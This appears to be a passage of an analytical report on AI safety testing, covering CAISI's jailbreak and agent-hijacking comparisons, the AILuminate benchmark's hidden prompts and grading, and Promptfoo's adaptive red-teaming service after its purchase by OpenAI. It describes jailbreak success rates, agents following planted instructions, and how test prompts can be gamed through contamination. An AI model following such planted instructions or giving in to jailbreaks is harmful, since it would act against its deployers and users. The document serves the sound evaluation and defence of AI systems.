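In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 public and private benchmarks. Under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection aimed at agents. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents running on the leading American models.

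NIST's summary gives that ratio without the two rates it compares. A ratio of twelve could mean 60% against 5%, or 1.2% against 0.1%, and a deployer would respond very differently to each.

CAISI doesn't sell a scanner, but it has its own stake in the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and it is the industry's main point of contact in the US government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His statement gives readers reason to check whether the comparison was fair.

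The comparison may be unfair because of how each model was run. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI tested locally run copies of the models, not the developers' hosted services. That can be true only of the models with public weights, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't let outsiders download GPT-5 or Opus 4. A hosted model may include filters added by its developer that a downloaded copy lacks. If so, the comparison measures what a deployer gets from each source, which is useful, but it doesn't isolate how well each developer trained its model.

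#### CAISI's reports in 2026

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a later Chinese model that includes DeepSeek V4 for comparison, states this difference explicitly. In the safety tests, the American models had all the filters that the public gets, while the Chinese models had no safeguards beyond their own training, as they would if a deployer ran them itself. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably more resistant to hijacking than the other open models, including DeepSeek's. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks it tried ever succeeded against GLM-5.2.

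That finding is favourable to a Chinese model. In May 2026, CAISI had also found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas its 2025 summary had emphasised that DeepSeek's models cost more. CAISI's political mandate evidently hasn't stopped it from publishing results that reflect well on Chinese models.

The May report covers only capability and cost, but it shows why testers should choose their tests in advance. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On a set that CAISI chose before seeing the results, V4 Pro was about eight months behind. A security vendor could instead select the tests that make a model look worst. Cisco partly avoided this problem by drawing its 50 requests at random, although it still chose the algorithm and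 the list the requests came from.

CAISI describes its methods for GLM-5.2 in far more detail than Cisco did for R1. In its tests with public hijacking attacks, CAISI used one set of scenarios to pick the strongest attack on each model and another to measure that attack's success rate. This matters because when many attacks are tested and the results are noisy, the top score is partly luck. Suppose a tester tries 30 jailbreaks on the same 30 requests, and each jailbreak has a true success rate of 10%. If the results are independent, the best jailbreak will more often than not succeed on at least seven requests, for a measured rate of 23% or more.

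The July report also includes a jailbreak test of almost exactly those dimensions. It used 30 malicious cyber requests and, for each model, the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI doesn't mention using a separate set of requests to choose the jailbreak, so the reported rates may be somewhat too high. But they may understate the danger from an attacker who tries several jailbreaks in turn.

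Outsiders still can't rerun most of this work because the cyber requests and HijackEval, the test for hijacking, are private. For its earlier agent tests, NIST adapted AgentDojo, an open framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. CAISI now discloses more about its methods but keeps some of its test material private, so readers of the July report can judge the design of the tests but have to trust CAISI about their contents.

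### What to demand from a vendor

A paying customer can ask Cisco for more information than its public post gives. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* (2026) is a guide for organisations choosing a red teaming vendor. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes its main warning signs, which are stock jailbreak libraries presented as original work, claims of complete coverage, and scores that nobody can trace to a method. OWASP wrote the criteria for customer work, so Cisco had no duty to meet them in a public post, but they show what a buyer would still have to request.

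| OWASP's criterion | Cisco's public report on R1 |
|---|---|
| People verify serious findings | Yes |
| The metric is transparent | ASR defined, but number of attempts missing |
| Others can reproduce the tests | Public list of requests, but private sample and algorithm |
| Logs allow an exact replay of an attack | None published |
| Tests cover tool calls and other actions as well as text | Text only |

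The guide also tells buyers to ask how long a vendor keeps their data, who can see it and whether it goes to other companies' models. A scan of a chatbot with access to customer records can produce transcripts full of personal data, and a model-based evaluator may send them all to an outside provider.

The German security-testing firm usd, in *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), calls OWASP's guide solid but says it gives too much prominence to automated tools. The firm sells manual tests, so its preference for human experts is unsurprising. It also criticises the guide's division of systems into simple and advanced, since even a plain chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. This second objection holds regardless of what the firm sells, because a buyer who classes a chatbot as simple may never ask for the tool and permission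 tests the chatbot needs.

Buyers should add the evaluator's error rates to OWASP's list, since a customer without the transcripts needs them to correct the reported attack success rate. Vendors also need to measure these rates to know how accurate their products are.

Cisco spent less than $50 on its assessment of DeepSeek R1, so a customer who pays thousands for a scan of similar size is mostly paying for the algorithm, its upkeep and the staff who explain the findings. That may be worth the money if the algorithm finds weaknesses that free tools miss. The customer can check this by running a free scanner on the same system first.

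Buyers should also check whether the contract forbids them to publish test results. The database company Oracle introduced such a term in the 1980s after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published benchmarks in which its product did badly. A scanner customer bound by a similar term could discover that the evaluator was wrong half the time and be unable to warn other buyers publicly.

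#### Reasons for secrecy

Vendors have good reasons to keep part of a scan private. An algorithm that finds new jailbreaks is expensive to develop, and competitors could copy it and criminals could use it once it was public. Developers could also train their models on the exact published prompts, which would improve the scores without fixing the underlying weakness.

But none of this explains why Cisco left out the number of attempts, the size of the model, or which of HarmBench's public requests it had used. Publishing an evaluator's error rates wouldn't help a criminal or a competitor much either. Where the material has to stay secret, a vendor could let an independent laboratory, under a confidentiality agreement, rerun the scan and relabel a sample of the replies, then publish the laboratory's findings.

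### Testing open and commercial scanners side by side

Finding out whether a paid scanner beats a free one requires running both on the same targets. Brokman and colleagues compared four model scanners this way, but all four were open. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) compared 15 scanners, including commercial products, but these search program source code for security faults and don't test a model's behaviour. Many such scanners now use language models to read the code.

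The test material was 26 small Python applications that other people had made insecure on purpose, mostly for teaching. Pellew and Raza labelled 676 real faults in them by hand, plus 120 traps, pieces of safe code that look dangerous. They measured each scanner's recall, the share of real faults it found, and its precision, the share of its warnings that were correct. To combine the two, they used

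F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R),

where P is precision and R is recall. This score gives recall nine times the weight of precision, on the grounds that a missed fault can lead to a breach while a false alarm only costs an analyst's time.

Kolega.Dev, a closed commercial scanner, scored highest, with 73.0 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model given a shared prompt, came second with 51.7. Pellew and Raza disclose in the paper that they work for the company that makes Kolega.Dev.

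The result depends on Pellew and Raza's choice of score. With equal weight on precision and recall, Sonnet leads with 60.9 and Kolega.Dev falls to sixth place with 52.4. Calculations from the published precision and recall show that the leader changes when recall counts for about 1.7 times as much as precision. They claim that specialised scanners stay ahead of general language models under every weighting they report, but their table contradicts this.

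The numbers of faults found and false alarms raised are more useful to a buyer than either score. Kolega.Dev's recall of 80.9% and precision of 38.8% imply that it found about 547 of the 676 faults and raised roughly 860 false alarms. Sonnet found about 337 faults and raised roughly 90 false alarms. A bank with a large security staff might reasonably prefer Kolega.Dev, while a small firm with one developer might prefer Sonnet.

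The results give little evidence that commercial scanners are better as a class. Among the older tools that rely on fixed patterns, the open-source Semgrep scored 17.7 and Snyk's commercial product scored 17.4. An open-source specialised scanner from GitHub scored 8.4, because it looks for just a few types of threat in each application.

Anyone can check these criticisms, because Pellew and Raza published the labels, the scoring code and every scanner's raw output. Only the workings of Kolega.Dev are private. Readers can apply a different weighting or check a label against the line of code it refers to. This makes a vendor's test of its own product far more credible than a percentage published without the data, but it also lets every vendor tune its next version to the 26 applications.

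A similar test of model scanners would need chatbots with known weaknesses, along with harmless replies that a careless evaluator might count as failures. It would also need the vendors' cooperation. Pellew and Raza wanted to include several other commercial AI scanners but could not get access to them.

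## AILuminate: a benchmark that keeps most of its test prompts secret

AILuminate is a benchmark for comparing the safety of general-purpose chatbots. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that grew out of a project to test the speed of AI computing, launched it in December 2024 with the AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to a Singapore government agency. In insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), MLCommons' president, Peter Mattson, argues that AI models need industry-standard tests just as cars and planes do. The English version has 24,000 prompts. Anyone can download 1,200 of them, but MLCommons bases its official grades on 12,000 others that it keeps secret.

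### How public prompts lose their value

The secrecy is meant to prevent contamination, which happens when a model's training data include the test. A model may then learn to refuse the exact test prompts but not the same requests worded differently, which raises its score without making it safer. Contamination can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, where public test prompts are posted. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of tools that detect prompt injection, concludes that the best-known public collections of such attacks are "almost certainly" in the training data of any modern detector built on a language model.

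*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect by deliberately contaminating a model. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 15,000 ordinary examples. They trained another on about 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of six entire benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, for a total of 13,735 examples. On those six benchmarks, the ordinary copy averaged 42.47% and the contaminated copy 53.27%. The score rose from 21.67% to 40.00% on a 2025 mathematics competition but stayed at 77.50% on another competition.

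A third copy, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples, averaged 61.18%, but the contaminated copy beat it on two of the six benchmarks. Anyone who compared the models only on those two would probably have picked the weaker one. Some of the 10.8-point gain may be real, since a model can learn mathematics from solved problems. The benchmarks also measured ability rather than safety.

Evidence about safety tests is less direct. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which detect harmful prompts or replies. It reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts not taken from public benchmarks. The researchers suggest contamination as a possible cause, but the new prompts may also have been harder.

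### What MLCommons publishes and what it withholds

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons built the test. It hired three suppliers to write new prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crimes, privacy and self-harm. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate a user who knows a little about safety rules and offers a misleading excuse. MLCommons then drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool, a practice set for developers' own tests and an official set for grading. Of the practice prompts, 10,800 are available only on request, although MLCommons calls the whole set "public" on its website.

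In an official test, a cloud service sends the prompts to the system one at a time, and several language models evaluate each reply. MLCommons trained some of these models on replies labelled by a majority vote of three people. It keeps the choice of models secret because a developer who had the evaluator could use it as a filter, block every reply it flagged and get a perfect score even if the system wasn't completely safe.

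| Part of the scan | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|
| Code | The software that runs the test |
| Prompts | 1,200 openly and 10,800 on request; the official 12,000 are secret |
| Evaluator | The judging guidelines and general design, but not the models or the rule for combining their verdicts |
| Raw transcripts | Nothing from the official test, since transcripts would reveal the prompts |
| Results | Grades overall and for each hazard |

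The secret prompts could leak. When MLCommons tests a hosted model, it sends the prompts to the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the benchmark's known risks. MLCommons has reserve prompts that it can swap into the official set, and a system that does much worse on the new prompts has probably learned the old ones. In early 2025, MLCommons was not searching the internet for leaked prompts.

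### How the grades work

A system's score S is the percentage of its replies that the evaluator labels as violations, which is the attack success rate (ASR) under another name. MLCommons divides this by the score of a reference system:

S* = S / S_ref.

To get S_ref, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their two scores. The last column of the table shows what the grades would mean if the reference failed 2% of prompts.

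| Grade | Rule | Failure rate if the reference fails 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S of 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less | Up to 1% |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to below 3 | From 3% to below 6% |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more | 6% or more |

Every grade except Excellent describes only how a system compares with small open models. If those models improve, a system can drop from Good to Fair without changing. A buyer therefore needs the percentage as well as the grade.

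The evaluator's false alarms also distort the grades, because they pull every system's ratio to the reference towards 1. This makes unsafe systems look better and systems safer than the reference look worse. Ghosh and colleagues say the evaluator raises many false alarms because they designed it to miss as few violations as possible. They argue that this matters much less for grades, since the reference's score has the same bias, but the bias doesn't cancel out in a ratio. Suppose the reference really fails 1% of prompts and another system fails 3%, so that S* is 3 and the grade is Poor. If the evaluator catches every violation but also flags 2% of the safe replies, the measured rates are about 3.0% and 4.9%. S* falls to about 1.7, and the system gets a Fair.

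The Excellent grade has a different problem. It allows at most 12 violations in 12,000 replies, but an evaluator that wrongly flagged 0.2% of safe replies would report about 24 violations in a perfectly safe system. No system has earned the grade, and the published material doesn't show whether the cause is unsafe replies or evaluator errors.

### Current versions and results

MLCommons lists version 1.0 of the safety benchmark and a draft version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark. Version 1.1 of the safety benchmark added the French prompts. TechBullion's *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* reports that this version was announced at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. MLCommons says support for Chinese and Hindi is still in development. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 59,624 test prompts and 109 tested models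 across the whole AILuminate family.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Phi 3.5 MoE and Gemma 2 9B as Very Good in English, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as Good. Their developers have since replaced these models, so the grades are little help in choosing a model now, but they do illustrate how the reference works. Gemma 2 9B is small enough to count towards the reference, and could only be Very Good if the other small model had at least twice its failure rate. GPT-4o's grade therefore compares it with the second-best small open model of the time.

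MLCommons published French grades for only three systems. It also named three models whose developers, xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, had forbidden benchmarking or asked it to leave out their results. Naming these models is better than silently omitting them, but if developers withdraw when they expect a bad grade, the graded systems will look safer than the market as a whole. Nvidia's absence is awkward because the AILuminate paper's first author works there.

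### What the jailbreak benchmark adds

The safety benchmark uses prompts that an ordinary user might write. *AILuminate Security*, by Goel, Parrish and colleagues, introduces the jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much worse a system does when the tester adds attack techniques. MLCommons calls this difference the Resilience Gap. Leon Derczynski, who created garak, co-wrote the paper.

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives results for 39 systems. All scored worse under attack, and 35 fell by at least one grade, including five that went from Good to Poor. None was graded above Good for jailbreak resistance. On the results page's scale, Good covers violation rates from 7.7% to 23.1%, which implies a reference rate of about 15.4%. A system could therefore give a violating reply to more than one prompt in five and still be graded Good.

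MLCommons withholds the systems' names because the benchmark is a draft, so a deployer can't use the results to choose a model. The results do support a general warning that a safety grade overstates resistance to attack.

MLCommons measures a system's baseline safety, before the attacks, with the 1,200 prompts that anyone can download. A model trained on those prompts would have an unrealistically good baseline, so its Resilience Gap would look too large unless the training also helped it resist the attacks. The official safety test was built to avoid this weakness.

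### A model that fails 2% of public prompts and 12% of hidden ones

Suppose a developer reports that its model failed 24 of the 1,200 open prompts (2%), and MLCommons then finds that it failed 1,440 of the 12,000 hidden ones (12%). If the prompts are independent, sampling error can't explain the difference, because the 95% confidence intervals run from about 1% to 3% and from about 11% to 13%. With only 50 prompts in each set, the same rates would mean one failure in the first set and six in the second, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine.

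The obvious suspicion is contamination. If so, the 12% is the better estimate of the model's failure rate on prompts it hasn't seen, and a buyer who relied on the public score would expect only a sixth as many failures. Contamination wouldn't prove that the developer cheated. The prompts may have entered the training data with other web text, or the developer may have used them to fix real faults, but the improvement didn't carry over to new wording.

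Harder hidden prompts could produce the same gap. Because MLCommons drew the practice and official sets at random from one pool, the full sets should be about equally hard. But Ghosh and colleagues don't explain how MLCommons chose the 1,200 prompts to post. If it held back the most dangerous ones, the posted prompts may be easier than the hidden ones.

The evaluator could also explain the difference. MLCommons trained it on replies to practice prompts, so it may make more mistakes on the hidden set. If the model's true failure rate were 2% on both sets, and the evaluator made no mistakes on the open prompts but wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe replies to the hidden ones, the measured rates would be 2% and about 12%. The set-up could also have differed, for example if the developer ran its own test with a filter that was switched off in the official one.

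A control model can help separate these causes. MLCommons already tests OLMo 1.0, an older model whose training data are open, so anyone can check whether the data contain the prompts. If OLMo failed 25% of the open prompts and 26% of the hidden ones, the two sets would be about equally hard, and contamination would be a more likely cause of the gap. If it failed 15% and 25%, harder hidden prompts or a worse evaluator could explain the whole gap.

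Outsiders can run a different check without any secret material by rewording the open prompts, keeping each request the same, and testing the model again. If its failure rate rises from 2% to about 12%, the model has probably learned the original wording. Someone would have to read a sample of the replies to make sure the rewording hadn't confused the evaluator.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders cannot find faulty prompts in the official set because it is secret. Chouldechova and colleagues found such faults in a jailbreak study only because its prompts were public. Before AILuminate launched, 15 volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism, across four languages. They checked at most 750 prompts in total, equal to about 3% of the number in the English version alone. The checks went well, but they were too few to rule out hundreds of bad prompts.

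Nobody outside MLCommons can repeat the scoring either. This matters because the AILuminate paper describes the evaluator's false-alarm rate as high in its main text but as reliably low in an appendix. Without the replies and labels, readers can't check which is true and have to trust MLCommons.

MLCommons has no model to sell, which makes it a more credible judge than a vendor. But its working group includes people from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and companies that sponsored the benchmark could choose to have their systems in the first results. This isn't evidence of favouritism, and developers' staff know a great deal about how models fail. But the secrecy makes it harder for MLCommons to prove that nobody at a tested company saw the hidden prompts.

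MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* make outside criticism harder still by declaring the publication of unofficial results "strictly prohibited". The rule stops a company from advertising a flattering score from the practice set, but it also applies to a researcher who wants to warn people that a practice-set result was much worse than the official grade. Oracle's contract term restricted the publication of database test results in much the same way.

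These drawbacks matter most to a deployer that wants to repair its own system. A grade of Fair for privacy doesn't show which replies were bad, so the deployer would learn more from a free scanner whose log it can read. Secrecy is more useful for comparing major developers, who have the skill to train on a public test and a commercial reason to do so. Even then, the grade applies only to the system that MLCommons tested. Most deployers add a new system prompt, which makes the system untested under MLCommons's rules.

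### Ways to reduce the cost

The practice set is the most useful remedy because it was drawn at random. If a researcher obtained the full set, read 400 prompts chosen at random and judged 20 of them (5%) faulty, the best estimate of the faulty share of the official set would also be 5%, with a range from about 3% to 8%. The estimate would not show which official prompts were faulty, and it would apply only until MLCommons brought in new prompts from elsewhere.

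Developers could also train their models on the practice set. MLCommons says its licence forbids this, but the 1,200 open prompts have a Creative Commons licence, CC BY 4.0, that lets anyone reuse them for any purpose with attribution. In early 2025 MLCommons had not added canaries, unique strings of text that can reveal whether a model has trained on the data. Training on the practice set shouldn't affect the official grade much unless the improvement carries over to new prompts, in which case the model really has become safer.

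Publishing the method lets outsiders criticise the design, including how false alarms affect the ratio. MLCommons also published a list of about 54 ways its benchmark could mislead people, with the safeguards it had and hadn't adopted. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) built on that work to review other benchmarks. But outsiders can't tell from the published method whether the operator followed it, or whether the secret prompts are any good.

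As with a commercial scan, an independent inspector under a confidentiality agreement could check the secret prompts and the evaluator, then publish the share of faulty prompts and the evaluator's error rates. The AILuminate paper describes volunteers and paid annotators but no such audit. The public would still have to trust the inspector, who should have no ties to the developers in the working group, and each additional person who reads the prompts makes a leak more likely.

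The remaining option is to retire old prompts and publish them with the replies and labels. Outsiders could then recompute past grades and find mistakes without weakening the current test. 0DIN similarly releases some of its pre-disclosure probes eventually. MLCommons owns the AILuminate prompts and has reserved the right to publish them. Writing replacements would cost money, and the old and new sets would need to overlap for a while to keep scores comparable. Any correction would also come too late for buyers who had already relied on a wrong grade. A fixed schedule, such as releasing a quarter of the official set every year, would at least limit the wait.

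Keeping the prompts secret does not remove the limits of a static test, because attackers who adapt to a system can defeat defences that passed a fixed test. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an expert who adapted attacks to a specific model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe replies than AILuminate measures. They cite preliminary work by the testing company PRISM Eval, in which the effectiveness of prompts rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvement. AILuminate also sends each prompt in a separate conversation, and Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) criticises this approach for understating the risk from attackers who keep trying. Cisco sells a competing kind of test, but MLCommons gives a similar warning on its own results page that a good grade means only that the test found no critical weakness.

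## Promptfoo: an open-source scanner bought by OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI, which unlike MLCommons sells models, bought Promptfoo, an open-source scanner that deployers use to test models from OpenAI and its rivals. Anyone can read Promptfoo's code, but by default the attacks and verdicts come largely from a service that Promptfoo runs itself. Outsiders can't inspect that service, which OpenAI acquired with the company.

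### From side project to open-core company

Ian Webster wrote the first version of Promptfoo in his spare time while leading a team that built LLM products at the chat company Discord. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, dates the public code to 28 April 2023. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, Webster had found that ordinary security tools couldn't test for prompt injection or for chatbots making unauthorized promises to customers. He and Michael D'Angelo founded a company around the tool in 2024 and raised about $23.4 million from investors.

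Promptfoo chose the open-core model. Its *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* lists a free Community edition, a paid Enterprise edition with shared accounts and continuous monitoring, and a paid On-Premise edition that runs on the customer's own computers.

Promptfoo's user figures all come from the company. In July 2025 it claimed more than 125,000 developers and over 30 Fortune 500 companies as users. By March 2026, Webster and D'Angelo claimed in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that it had more than 350,000 developers, 130,000 of them active each month, and teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 (at least 126 companies). The apparent fourfold rise in companies may partly reflect a change in definition, because the July figure counted companies running the paid platform in production, while the March figure counted companies with teams that "rely on" Promptfoo and may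 include users of the free edition.

### The promises of 9 March 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase on 9 March and said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the price was undisclosed. By April, the project's public page described Promptfoo as part of OpenAI.

OpenAI said it would continue building the open-source project. Webster and D'Angelo promised to maintain it for "any AI model or application" and to support a diverse range of providers. D'Angelo, posting on Hacker News as dangelosaurus, added that the code would stay public under the same licence and that the team would keep reviewing outsiders' changes and publishing releases.

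The promises are clear about the code but vague about the service. They don't guarantee free users a minimum number of tests or keep the terms fixed until a set date. The promise to support other providers means users can still scan Anthropic's Claude, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to developing equally good attacks against Claude or to keeping what it learns from those scans away from its own model developers.

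### Which parts are open

Promptfoo uses some familiar words differently. It calls its packaged tests "plugins" and its methods of delivering an attack "strategies". A "probe" is one request to the target, so a single plugin can use up many probes.

According to Promptfoo's *Architecture*, the program on the user's machine asks the company's cloud service for an attack, sends it to the target and evaluates the reply. If the attack fails, the program generates a follow-up that takes the earlier attempts into account. It stops when an attack succeeds or it reaches the maximum number of attempts. The test is therefore adaptive, and much of its effectiveness depends on the models that write the attacks.

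Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* listed 157 plugins in June 2026 and marked 115 of them (73%) as needing the company's service in the free edition. These 115 include tests for bias, medical and financial errors, prompt injection through material the model reads, and misbehaviour by coding agents. The other 42 include tests for leaks of personal data and disclosure of the system prompt. Eleven of the 42 draw on published research collections such as HarmBench.

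| Part of the scan | Who controls it in the free edition |
|---|---|
| Code | Public under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell it |
| Prompts | Promptfoo's service writes them for 115 of 157 plugins |
| Evaluator | A model on Promptfoo's service by default, but the user can substitute another |
| Raw transcripts | Saved on the user's machine |
| Results | Saved on the user's machine |

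The free edition also has a limit of 10,000 requests to the target per month. A scan with 40 plugins, ten tests per plugin, and an adaptive attack that makes up to 25 requests per test could use the whole month's allowance, leaving none for a second scan to check whether a fix worked. Promptfoo attributes the limit to the cost of running the models that write and judge the tests. But according to a January 2026 version of Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference*, requests also counted toward the limit when users supplied those models themselves. Promptfoo's costs can't explain that part of the rule, which gives heavy users a reason to buy the Enterprise edition.

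#### What leaves the user's machine

Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* describes the defaults as of October 2026. If the user has neither an OpenAI key nor a suitable OpenAI login on the machine, Promptfoo's servers receive a description of the application, the plugin settings and the user's e-mail address. For grading, they also receive each attack and the target's reply. If a customer-service chatbot reveals a real address during the scan, Promptfoo receives that address too. Passwords stored in the machine's settings stay there, but the company warns users not to type real secrets into its set-up forms.

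A user with an OpenAI key sends the same work to OpenAI through their own account, except for the plugins that only Promptfoo's service can run. Different companies ran these two services before the purchase. OpenAI now owns both, so a deployer that wants to avoid OpenAI has to choose another provider or run a model locally.

Promptfoo promises on its public page that "your prompts never leave your machine", but this refers to evals, its name for ordinary quality tests. A deployer could easily assume it also covers safety scans.

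Promptfoo can run scans without its hosted service. Its *Frequently asked questions* gives five settings for offline use and tells users to add a local model, but warns that the settings "are not a network firewall". A deployer that needs certainty has to block the connection itself. The free edition also loses the 115 plugins when offline, because only the paid On-Premise edition can run them that way. A clinic that can't send patients' data to an outside company must therefore pay for the full set of tests or use the smaller one. Microsoft turned hosted generation off by default in GenAIScript, a scripting tool that can run Promptfoo scans.

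Turning off the service also weakens the attacks. Of Promptfoo's three default strategies, one sends the original test unchanged and the other two are jailbreak methods that need the service. An offline user who doesn't choose replacements is left with only the unchanged tests. A model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, which failed only under attack, could then get a very low attack success rate (ASR) because the tests were easier.

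### Repeating a Promptfoo scan

Promptfoo's service writes new attacks for each application, so two people who run the same version with the same settings can get different prompts. The company can also change the models behind the service without releasing a new version of the code. Readers can therefore learn little about what a Promptfoo scan contained from the program's version number, which would identify the tests in a scanner with fixed prompts.

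The remedy is to keep the generated tests, which Promptfoo saves in a file. Its instructions for AI coding agents recommend rerunning the existing file before generating a new one. If a deployer publishes the file, outsiders can send the same opening attacks to the same system. They still can't repeat an adaptive attack exactly, because the service generates the follow-up messages during the run, and replaying the recorded messages word for word would make the test static.

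Grading has a similar problem. According to Promptfoo's *Release Notes* (2026), users have been able to read the judging model's full instructions since December 2025, but they can't keep a copy of a judging model that runs on somebody else's servers. Fujitsu's work on garak showed how much a scan's result can depend on the judge. A user who needs stable verdicts can grade with a downloaded model and record its version.

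Suppose 60 of 500 attacks succeed in a deployer's March scan, an ASR of 12%, and 90 of 500 succeed in September, an ASR of 18%. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise. The system may have become weaker, Promptfoo's service may have started writing better attacks, or the hosted judging model may have become stricter. To test the first explanation, the deployer can rerun the saved March tests on the September system and have one downloaded model judge both the old and new replies. If the ASR is about 12% both times, the system probably hasn't become weaker. The same downloaded model can then judge the transcripts from the original September scan. If the ASR is again 18%, the attacks improved, and if it is 12%, the hosted judge changed.

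This works only for a deployer that saved the files in March. If OpenAI closed the service, users of the free edition could no longer generate new tests with the 115 plugins but could still re-score their existing transcripts.

### What ownership could distort

OpenAI earns more when customers choose its models over Claude or Gemini, and some of those customers use Promptfoo to decide. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has biased a scan in its own favour. It also has reason not to, because it is selling Promptfoo's technology to its corporate customers as protection, and a scanner that missed faults in OpenAI's models would leave those customers exposed.

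The results could still become unfair without anyone intending it. OpenAI can train its models on attacks from the service it now owns, which would make them better at resisting those attacks. Rivals could collect the same attacks only by using the service as customers. This is another case of contamination. Unless the improvement carried over to other attacks, a comparison made with Promptfoo would overstate how well OpenAI's models resist attacks relative to rivals' models.

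A small bias in grading would be hard to notice. Suppose two models each fail 100 of 500 attacks, but the judging model misses 25 of the first model's failures and only five of the second's. The reported failure rates are 15% and 19%, so the first model looks safer. A customer who read 100 passed replies from each model would find, on average, about six missed failures for the first and one for the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading all 830 passed replies would reveal the bias, but few customers would do it. Using a judge from a third developer, with no stake in either model, is an easier precaution.

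OpenAI's models were already central to Promptfoo before the purchase. In January 2026, the documentation presented an OpenAI key as the simplest alternative to Promptfoo's own service, so even then a customer could have had an OpenAI model judge an OpenAI model. The purchase moved the choice of default from a company that didn't compete with Anthropic or Google to one that does.

#### Access to users' findings

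The transcripts may be more useful to OpenAI than any influence over scores. A deployer that uses the default settings to scan a product built on Claude sends an OpenAI company a description of the product and a record of which attacks worked. Together, these records would show where rivals' models are weak and what their customers are building. *Data Handling and Privacy* lists what the servers receive but gives no retention period and no rule about sharing the data with OpenAI's model developers. Deployers would have to look for those terms in the privacy policy or negotiate them in a contract.

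The Next Web reports that Promptfoo's website named teams at Anthropic and Google among its users. Those teams have the strongest reason to avoid the hosted service and the skill to do without it. A small firm that builds on Claude has less reason to avoid it and less skill to replace it. One participant in the Hacker News discussion worried that teams using Claude, Gemini or local models would "lose their independent testing tool". Those teams can still run Promptfoo, but it is no longer independent of OpenAI.

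OpenAI could address much of this concern by publishing a rule that bars its model teams from seeing scan data and letting an outside auditor check compliance. Dated versions of the hosted generators and judges would also make results easier to compare.

#### Neglect of rivals' models

OpenAI could also harm competitors by being slow to support their new models. Deployers need a scanner to connect to new models soon after release and to test their new features. If support for OpenAI's products arrived in days and support for Google's in months, Google's customers would have a worse scanner even though nobody had removed anything. Outsiders can detect this more easily than a bias in the hosted service because the record of changes is public. They can also write the missing connection themselves.

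### What the licence can and can't prevent

The MIT licence protects users mainly against changes to the code. If a new version skipped certain tests for OpenAI's models, or counted borderline replies in their favour, anyone comparing the two versions could see it. Users could then fork the project, which means starting a separately managed version from the last code they trusted. OpenAI could publish later versions under a stricter licence, but copies that people already have would keep the old terms. Forking takes little effort. One public copy of Promptfoo from August 2026 holds 8,699 recorded changes, nearly all presumably inherited from the original.

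Maintaining a fork is much harder. Its maintainers would need to keep up with new models and, more importantly, replace the service. Promptfoo describes each plugin as "a trained model" that produces attacks, and publishing the code that calls a model doesn't make the model itself public. The maintainers could keep the 42 plugins that work without the service, but they would have to rebuild the other 115 or keep sending requests to Promptfoo, which OpenAI owns and which could refuse them.

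Outsiders can't read the hosted models' instructions, but they can experiment on the service. They could put one model behind two addresses, describe it to Promptfoo as an OpenAI product at one and an Anthropic product at the other, and compare the attacks and verdicts over many runs. A consistent difference would be evidence of bias. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence of fairness, because the service could recognise the model from its replies, whatever the description said. Promptfoo has a plugin that tests whether a system can be tricked into revealing which model it runs on.

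#### Codex Security

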